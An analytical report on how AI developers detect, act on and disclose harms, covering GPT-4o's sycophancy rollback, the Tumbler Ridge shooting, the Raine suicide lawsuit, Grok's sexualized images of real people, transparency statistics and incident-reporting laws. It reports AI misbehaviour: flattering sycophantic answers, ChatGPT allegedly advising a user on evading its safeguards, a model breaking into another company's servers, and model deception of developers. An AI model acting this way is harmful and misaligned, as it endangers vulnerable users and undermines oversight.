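In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account, from May 2, adds that the update combined several changes, including changes to the model's use of memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this combined effect.

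Monitoring after release worked much better. OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and started the full withdrawal on Monday. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of bad advice could have reached many people. OpenAI published no estimate of how many conversations went wrong or what users did afterwards.

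OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems of behavior or personality even when the metrics look good, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. It is still hard to say how much weight testers' doubts deserve, because OpenAI has not published how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they have doubts about every update, giving them a veto would stop every release. But even an unreliable warning can justify another week of testing, since a week's delay is less disruptive than withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people.

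### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the killer's account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. When the killer's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for recognizing returning banned users had missed.

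According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the police, and management decided against it.

Survivors and victims' families make the more serious allegation that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that officials responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that political or public relations concerns had played any part. He also said it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, was involved in the original decision.

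The government of British Columbia also sued, claiming that one telephone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested this claim or the plaintiffs' other allegations. The claim is hard to test because nobody knows what the police would have found in June 2025 or what they could have done about it. Both sides agree that OpenAI detected the account, had people review it, banned it and did not call the police.

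O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today. The company's criteria now recognize that someone may be planning violence without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date to ChatGPT, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months" earlier, so it may have changed them before the shooting. If it did, rechecking the accounts it had recently banned for violence might have led it to report this one to the police in time, but O'Leary does not mention any recheck.

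She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) added that reviewers read flagged messages with the surrounding conversation, and that investigators use structured criteria to assess a small number of the most worrying cases.

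OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026).

Much of the dispute now concerns what ChatGPT wrote. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a complaint that the husband of the murdered educational assistant filed on December 8. He alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Van Rootselaar, discussed firearms and mass killing with her, and advised her on getting past its safeguards. In a motion filed two days earlier, OpenAI counted more than 1,800 prompts that the model had declined and over 500 messages in which it urged her to seek professional help. OpenAI also said that more than 10,000 messages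 did not mention the school or any plaintiff.

These counts do not measure how often ChatGPT gave dangerous help, because a model can refuse 1,800 prompts and still answer another dangerous one. Very few users can have had 1,800 prompts refused, so a system that totaled each user's refusals might have flagged her. How much this counts against OpenAI's monitoring depends on how many of the refusals came on the second account, which the company says it did not know about until after the shooting.

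The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs, leaving out advice about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited privacy law and the police investigation as reasons to keep the logs secret, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. Outsiders may soon be able to use the logs to judge what the reviewers saw in June 2025 and whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

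### Whether to call the police sooner

*The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante's commentary for the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, argues that the law should decide when AI companies have to report a user. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals must report patients who seem to pose a serious threat. She thinks companies that set their own thresholds and face no consequences for getting them wrong will tend to do nothing. O'Leary's letter somewhat supports this argument, since OpenAI would now report an account it chose not to report in 2025, and no law required either decision.

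The law professor Michael Geist takes the opposite view in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He warns that if the threshold for reporting users to the police is too low, innocent people could face investigations or worse, companies would watch their users more closely, and the same duty might spread to email and documents stored online. He accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better in this case, but he thinks OpenAI should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He wants companies to publish their criteria for reporting and the number of reports they make each year.

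When OpenAI described its policy of police referrals in 2025, Futurism raised practical objections. It asked how the company would find a user's exact location, and what would stop someone from making threats to ChatGPT in another person's name to get the police to raid that person, a form of abuse known as swatting.

The number of false alarms depends on how rare real attackers are. Suppose that reviewers read 10,000 accounts a year that discuss violence, and that 10 belong to people who will carry out an attack. Under a strict rule, they report 50 accounts, including 4 of the 10 attackers. Under a looser rule, they report 2,000 accounts, including 8 of the attackers:

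*precision under the strict rule = 4 ÷ 50 = 8%*

*precision under the looser rule = 8 ÷ 2,000 = 0.4%*

The looser rule adds four attackers to those reported to the police, but it also adds 1,946 people who would not have attacked anyone, or almost 490 for each additional attacker. If the police stop one in four of the attackers reported to them, the looser rule prevents one more attack a year.

Whether this is worth it depends on what a report leads to. Many people would accept 2,000 conversations with a trained officer to prevent a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 2,000 armed searches. The comparison with banks is weak here because a report of a suspicious transfer adds an entry to a file, whereas a report of planned violence may send armed officers to the home of a teenager who was writing a horror story. Fear of being reported could also keep people with violent thoughts from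 discussing them with a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help, although it might lead some to talk to a person instead.

The Tumbler Ridge case supports reporting the few accounts that alarm experienced reviewers more than it supports reporting every automated flag. If the account of the staff debate is right, this user had already stood out from the many who only write about violence. Sending such disputed cases to outside specialists would produce far fewer false alarms than lowering the reporting threshold for everyone. Giansante reports that Canadian officials and OpenAI discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations.

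### Lawsuits over suicides

When a user mentions suicide, the response depends almost entirely on what the model writes. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to direct such users to professional help instead of contacting the police.

According to Bond, people had filed more than 30 lawsuits, most of them about ChatGPT, against AI companies before September 2026 over suicides, shootings and other harms that chatbot users suffered or caused. One of the earliest came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California student who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. Their lawsuit contains unusually detailed allegations about what OpenAI's systems detected.

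According to Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. ChatGPT's count is less informative than it looks, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The flagged messages matter more because, if the systems flagged them while Adam was alive, OpenAI had a record of his distress that grew over several months.

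In their *First Amended Complaint*, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of their son's conversations with ChatGPT, although ChatGPT routinely refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. They also allege that by March 2025 he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, and that 67% of his conversations touched on mental health. According to the complaint, he uploaded a photograph of his preparations for suicide on the day he died, and OpenAI's moderation tool gave it a self-harm score of 0%.

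Giving the photograph a score of zero would be a failure to detect the danger, and raising 377 flags without any intervention would be a failure to respond to it. The score may differ from what ChatGPT's own systems recorded that night, because it comes from the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. An image classifier given only one picture also lacks the months of conversation that would have made the picture's meaning obvious.

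OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), its lawyers told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. They also wrote that he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, and that he had told ChatGPT that people around him ignored his cries for help. Both sides' figures can be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give dangerous answers on other occasions. Counting messages cannot establish *c*, the model's share of the harm, for one person, so it cannot show whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT.

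The Raines also criticize how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. In tests with a single harmful prompt, the model had a perfect score for requests about self-harm instructions. It scored 73.5% in tests with several exchanges, which OpenAI published in the system card for GPT-5. The two tests used different prompts, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI itself wrote that its safeguards can "degrade" in long exchanges, as Daily Journal reports. ChatGPT might recommend a hotline when a user first mentions suicide and, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules.

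Heavy use increases the danger even if the safeguards do not weaken. If a model gives a harmful reply to one in 1,000 messages about suicide, somebody who sends 300 such messages a day has a 26% chance of getting a harmful reply each day and is almost certain to get at least one within a month. The failure rate per message is therefore a poor measure of the risk to heavy users, who are probably in the greatest danger.

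The complaint also raises the problem that the rules a model is tested against may be wrong. The Raines allege that OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm until May 2024, after which they required it to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. If so, a model could have scored well on compliance by continuing to talk. The old rule also had risks, since a person in crisis who gets a flat refusal may not ask anyone else for help. To choose between the rules, OpenAI would have needed evidence of what happened to users under each, which a compliance score does not provide.

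The Raines make a weaker argument in their complaint when they quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers as evidence about the model Adam used. OpenAI was describing the April 25, 2025 update, which it released two weeks after his death. The earlier version may also have been sycophantic, but the admission does not prove it.

After the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls, including the alerts that Common Sense Media later tested. The company also said GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. In October 2025, six months after Adam died, it published its first estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

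### Sexualized images made with Grok

In the Grok case, outsiders published the first figures. Grok has an account on X, xAI's social network, where users can publicly ask it to alter pictures. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs. The requests multiplied after December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Researchers could collect the results because Grok posted them publicly.

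The nonprofit AI Forensics published the first analysis, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), on January 5. Two larger estimates followed on January 22. One came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online abuse, and the other from The New York Times, in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

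| Source | Dates of the images | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | at least 41% |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualized images of women, men or children | 65% |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. According to an analytics company, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8. Applying their 41% rate to that total gives 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

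CCDH drew its sample at random and sorted it with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts. CCDH judged 12,995 of the 20,000 images to be sexualized and applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million:

*12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million*

In the same way, 101 sexualized images that probably showed children became an estimate of about 23,000.

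With a random sample of this size, chance has little effect on the larger figure, which has a 95% interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The interval for the images of children is proportionally wider, about 19,000 to 28,000, because that estimate comes from only 101 cases. Labeling errors could matter more than chance. If the process wrongly labeled one image in 400 as a sexualized picture of a child, those errors would account for 50 of the 101 cases. The estimate therefore depends on how carefully people checked those images, and it would be too low if the process missed real cases.

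The estimates of 1.8 and 3.0 million differ mainly because they cover different images. The lower one, described as conservative by the people who made it, includes only images of women. CCDH also counted images of men and children, and its definition of a sexualized image included people in underwear or swimwear. Neither definition requires the person to be real or to have refused consent, so the totals may include invented characters and people who altered their own photos. Still, three groups using different samples and definitions all found that such images made up a large part of Grok's output, which makes the scale hard to doubt.

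A developer that watched only the share of sexualized images could have missed the surge. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and 4.4 million in the nine days after. If AI Forensics' 53% also held for the earlier period, about 165,000 of the earlier images showed people in minimal attire. The share stayed roughly the same, but the number of people who could be harmed grew more than tenfold, so the change in the product *N × p × q × s × c* was mostly in *N*.

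X was measuring its traffic. On January 6, its head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the previous days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. Two days later, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. In mid-January, it said that it would stop anyone from using the account to create images of real people in revealing clothing, and that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. X and xAI did not respond to a request for comment from Conger and colleagues, so they did not dispute the estimates or offer their own.

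The restrictions had a measurable effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. But Grok's separate app and website could still produce far more explicit images, including full nudity. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the app still undressed real people in photos. Some users may have moved to the app or website. Outsiders could not count images made in private, so the fall on X does not show how much the total fell.

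### Failures to measure and failures to act

A warning can lead to prevention only if several steps succeed. For a planned attack that someone discusses with a chatbot, the chance of stopping it is roughly

*chance of detection × chance that reviewers see the danger × chance of a report × chance that the police prevent the attack*

Suppose these are 80%, 80%, 10% and 50%. The company would then help stop 3.2% of such attacks. Perfect detection would raise this only to 4%, but reporting half of the dangerous cases instead of a tenth would raise it to 16%. A developer that already detects most dangerous cases therefore gains little from a better classifier if it seldom acts on them.

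Van Rootselaar's first account reached the third step. A more sensitive classifier would have made no difference, because reviewers had already read the messages. With her second account, the failure was one of measurement, because OpenAI did not know that a user it had banned for violence had returned.

OpenAI's main problem with GPT-4o was that it had no test for sycophancy, and sycophantic responses did well in the A/B test. Staff saw the testers' unease but set it aside as weak evidence, then acted within days once they had clear evidence from users. Grok's images were visible to anyone who looked at its account, so xAI's delay in restricting them was a failure to act, regardless of what it had tested beforehand.

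In the Raine case, the answer depends on facts a court would have to establish, mainly whether any person or system received the 377 flags while Adam was alive, and what the recipient was supposed to do with them. If OpenAI generated the flags only to estimate how common self-harm is, they could have been accurate and still had no way of reaching anyone who could help him.

A company can fix a gap in measurement with new tests, but to fix a failure to act, it has to decide in advance what it will do about a given result and who can enforce that decision. OpenAI might, for example, delay any release that two expert testers object to, or send a user's account to an outside specialist whenever a reviewer wants to call the police. Such rules would sometimes delay a harmless update or expose an innocent user's conversations to a stranger, but they would also make it harder for managers to dismiss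 a warning because it is inconvenient.

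## Publishing the results and checking them from outside

Outsiders can see whether a company acts on its own warnings only if it publishes its findings or lets someone else look. In March 2022, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. As of December 2026, some such statistics are public, but they are scattered across several pages and posts. Most also omit the total needed to turn a count into a rate.

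### What the companies publish

The OpenAI page *Trust & transparency* gives half-yearly counts of child-safety reports and of government requests for user data, but no totals for banned accounts or appeals. OpenAI's threat reports describe cases that its investigators selected. OpenAI has not updated its October 2025 estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, so regular statistics may follow in 2027. OpenAI has promised "meaningful findings" but has not listed the metrics the first edition will contain, so the company will decide which findings are meaningful.

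Anthropic publishes more about enforcement. The table combines figures from the two companies' transparency pages with police referrals and prevalence estimates from their other publications. NCMEC is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that passes reports of child sexual abuse to the police.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 11.4 million, January–June 2026 | No total |
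| Appeals against bans | 398,000 filed, 42,000 bans overturned, January–June 2026 | No total |
| Reports to NCMEC | 15,079, January–June 2026 | 126,597, January–June 2026 |
| Referrals to police over possible violence | No total | More than 200, July–September 2026 |
| Prevalence (one example) | Severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, one week of December 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, October 2025 |

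Only the last row has a denominator. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so 200 referrals in a quarter is about one for every 4.5 million users. That is a very low number, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it should be higher. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests or the total for any earlier quarter.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. In one, OpenAI alerted the FBI, and Brazilian police then arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. A court case may show whether he intended to carry them out. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Two cases out of 200 cannot show how often a referral prevents violence, and a company would naturally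 pick its most convincing cases.

Police also ask OpenAI for data. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 309 government requests and disclosed data in response to 209 of them. It received 794 requests in the next six months. These figures reflect how often investigators seek data about ChatGPT users, for any crime, so they are a poor guide to how much harm ChatGPT does.

Google publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC, but *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a story from December 2025, notes that Google does not specify what share of them is related to AI. Meta has for years estimated the prevalence of several kinds of prohibited content in what people see on Facebook and Instagram, but those estimates cannot be used as a rate of harmful outputs from its chatbot. NCMEC found that more than half of xAI's reports in 2025 lacked enough information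 to work out where the offense had happened, though it says the reports improved significantly in early 2026.

### Companies that look harder report more

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but does not require them to search for it. A company that searches thoroughly therefore reports more than one that doesn't, even if both have the same amount on their servers.

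NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports connected to generative AI in 2025. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had scanned its AI training data for suspected abuse images, and these contained no information that police could use to find an offender or a victim. Excluding Amazon's reports, a little over 182,000 involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. These are the cases most readers would have in mind, and they make up about an eighth of the total.

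The confusion begins with NCMEC's reporting form, which has a checkbox labeled "Generative AI". The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies mean different things by ticking it. A tick might mean that a model made the image, that a user uploaded an old photograph to a chatbot, or that someone found the image in a training set.

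The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI have the same weakness. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent in the first half of 2026, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known images. These reports mostly show that people uploaded known material to Claude, and they do not measure harmful outputs. A year earlier Anthropic reported only 613 items, but that figure counted pieces of content instead of reports, and the company had not yet added a classifier for images not on any list. OpenAI warns that it may send several reports about one user or one image, so its total is not the number of offenders.

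More reports do not always help children. The Washington Times (2026) describes letters in which Senator Charles Grassley told technology companies he was alarmed by reports with too little data. It adds that false positives overwhelm investigators. Ranking companies by number of reports would reward careless reporting.

### Why bans cannot be ranked

Anthropic's count of banned accounts grew from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 to 1.45 million in the second and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. This more than sixteenfold increase does not show that misuse grew at the same rate, because Anthropic also broadened its description of what the count covers. In August 2025, its page described the bans as actions against users who broke its usage policy. By January 2026, the description also included violations of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. The total may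 therefore now include people who used Claude for harmless purposes from an unsupported country. Anthropic does not publish a breakdown of bans by reason or the total number of accounts.

Comparing two companies is harder still. The number of bans depends on roughly four things:

*bans = abusers × accounts each one opens × share detected + bans for other reasons*

In an invented example, two companies have 100 million users each. Company A has a million abusers with one account each and detects 10% of those accounts. Company B has 100,000 abusers, who open five accounts each because registration is easy, and it detects 80% of those accounts. It also bans 600,000 people for living in unsupported countries.

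*Company A: 1,000,000 × 1 × 10% + 0 = 100,000 bans*

*Company B: 100,000 × 5 × 80% + 600,000 = 1,000,000 bans*

Company B has ten times as many bans as Company A and a tenth as many abusers. It leaves 100,000 abusive accounts open, while Company A leaves 900,000. The published totals don't show which product is more dangerous or which company is more vigilant, though a newspaper could use them to claim that B is either.

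Appeals give some idea of how many bans are mistaken. In both halves of 2025, the number of bans Anthropic overturned was about 3% of the number of appeals. In the first half of 2026 this rose to 10.6%. If people who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes. If everyone with a good case appealed, only 42,000 were. The true number is probably in between, because wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal, but many will open an account elsewhere instead. Anthropic could narrow the range by having staff recheck a random sample of 1,000 bans and publishing the result.

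The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to report on standard templates. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers ChatGPT and its search feature, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers the services that fall within the law's scope. The templates make the reported categories more alike, but the companies' classifiers may still differ in quality.

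### Duties to report incidents

Some governments now require developers to report individual incidents. In Europe, the EU's AI Act imposes this duty, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers of the most capable models can fulfill it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes incident reporting. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to Meta.

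Under the code, a company reports to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must do so if its model led to a serious incident directly or indirectly, or if it has reasonable grounds to suspect this. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
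- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment

The company must report the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, and what it has done or recommends that the authorities do. It updates its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the case.

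California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers much less. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident: access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The last kind does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. Developers briefly describe the incident, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

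New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines. California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so the Tumbler Ridge attack, in which eight people were murdered, would not count. Neither would a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. Both could qualify under the European code if they happened in the EU, though a company that denies its model contributed might argue that it has nothing to report. A model that breaks into another company's servers also fits the European list better than California's, unless the model deceived its developer or somebody was hurt.

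Both sets of rules require reports of harm after it has happened. Nobody had been hurt yet when OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge killer's first account in June 2025, so neither set would have required a report to a regulator at that point.

The public does not see the reports because California exempts them from its public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymized summary in 2027 at the earliest. So far, outsiders mostly know about incidents that companies chose to describe. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six reports on unexpected or worrying behavior by its models during the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new internal process for staff to report safety issues. OpenAI used its own criteria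 for what to publish, so the six reports do not establish a rate of one incident a month.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can also show confidential evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It compares such evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, which is a little generous because bank examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR depends on Anthropic's invitation.

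Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an early result about the speed of AI research. This is a separate subject from misuse, but the work is a good test of what access can achieve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative.

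METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, though it thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate for 1.97, but they leave different impressions, and only someone with the private figure could have noticed this.

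OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations work under tighter terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI approves the people who take part, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of any non-public information. Transluce will say publicly which requests OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

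Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted report. If Transluce had found a problem in the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, the problem could have appeared in the committee's report, but Transluce could not have published it.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another restriction on Apollo Research, which cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects readers from unverified rumors, but it also gives the company some control over testimony that might embarrass it. OpenAI cannot, however, ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

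*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is normal for a security flaw, since attackers could use it before it is fixed. There is less reason to delay a finding that a published harm rate was wrong.

OpenAI's chief executive promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than that. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but considers the promise unmet. He also thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

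Both programs are better than nothing, and an evaluator who can report that evidence is missing is much more useful than one who must stay silent. But the programs depend on the companies' consent, and METR accepted less control for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, where the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

None of this yet tests the figures on harm to users. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they will not show whether 0.07% of users really have signs of psychosis or mania. An embedded evaluator could check that number with fairly little work by measuring the classifier's precision and recall on OpenAI's premises and publishing only those two figures. Researchers without such access can replay public chat data through a model, but this cannot show how many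 people in distress use it.

### What courts and regulators can obtain

A valid subpoena can compel a company to hand over information that researchers can only request. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same month, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

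Suits like these could reveal what the transparency pages omit, such as classifiers' error rates or memos about a figure that the company decided not to publish. British Columbia is suing in a California court, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised. Dated internal records would help settle whether it did. But evidence from a lawsuit arrives late, and each side selects it to support its own case. Documents that a regulator obtains may also stay confidential unless the case goes to trial.

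Public incident databases are quicker. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor collect cases largely from news coverage, so they are useful for finding examples but unreliable for counting cases. They miss private scams that no journalist hears about, while a famous case may generate dozens of articles. A rise in new entries could reflect more harm or more reporters covering AI.

### The incentives, and the case for secrecy

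A company that publishes candid findings about harm risks having them used against it. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates led to headlines about a mental health crisis, and the parents of Adam Raine quoted the company's admission about flattery in their lawsuit. After such cases, a lawyer might advise another company to measure less, because plaintiffs can't cite figures that were never calculated.

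Publishing bans, referrals and stories of dismantled criminal networks carries less risk, since they advertise the company's vigilance. Consumer protection law may add to the imbalance, because a false claim about safety is easier to challenge than silence. Requiring every large developer to report the same rates for the same quarter would help, because a company would no longer look worse than its competitors just for disclosing its rates.

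The companies have serious reasons for withholding some information. Conversations about suicide or illness are among the most private records a person creates, and a detailed enough summary can identify somebody in a small town. A description of how a classifier works can help abusers get around it. Anthropic also says that some details, such as its computing resources and training methods, are commercially sensitive.

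Critics answer that these reasons justify withholding much less than the companies do. For example, the yearly count of police referrals that Geist wants would identify nobody. The judge's order to release most of the Tumbler Ridge chat logs also showed that such records can be released in part.

The critics are right that publishing totals, denominators and the dates on which definitions changed would not help a fraudster much. Their argument is weaker for recall, the share of abuse that a classifier finds. A table showing that a classifier finds 95% of one kind of abuse and 30% of another would show abusers which kind is more likely to go undetected. Companies could publish an overall figure and give the detailed table to an evaluator or regulator. They could also withhold very small counts to protect individuals, as statistical offices do.

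### Judging a published figure

These questions apply to any figure a company publishes about harm:

- What is the unit? Users, messages, accounts, reports and images give different numbers for the same events.
- Out of how many, and over what period? "More than 200 referrals" has a period but no total.
- Which users and products did the company leave out? Business accounts and the API are often missing.
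- How did it find the cases, and what are the method's precision and recall?
- Did the definition, the classifier or the user base change since the last figure?
- Did the company publish on a fixed schedule, or choose the moment?
- Who outside the company has seen the underlying data, and what could the company remove from their report?
- How far is the thing counted from an injured person? Bans, flags and refusals all happen on the company's servers, and the harm usually happens somewhere else.
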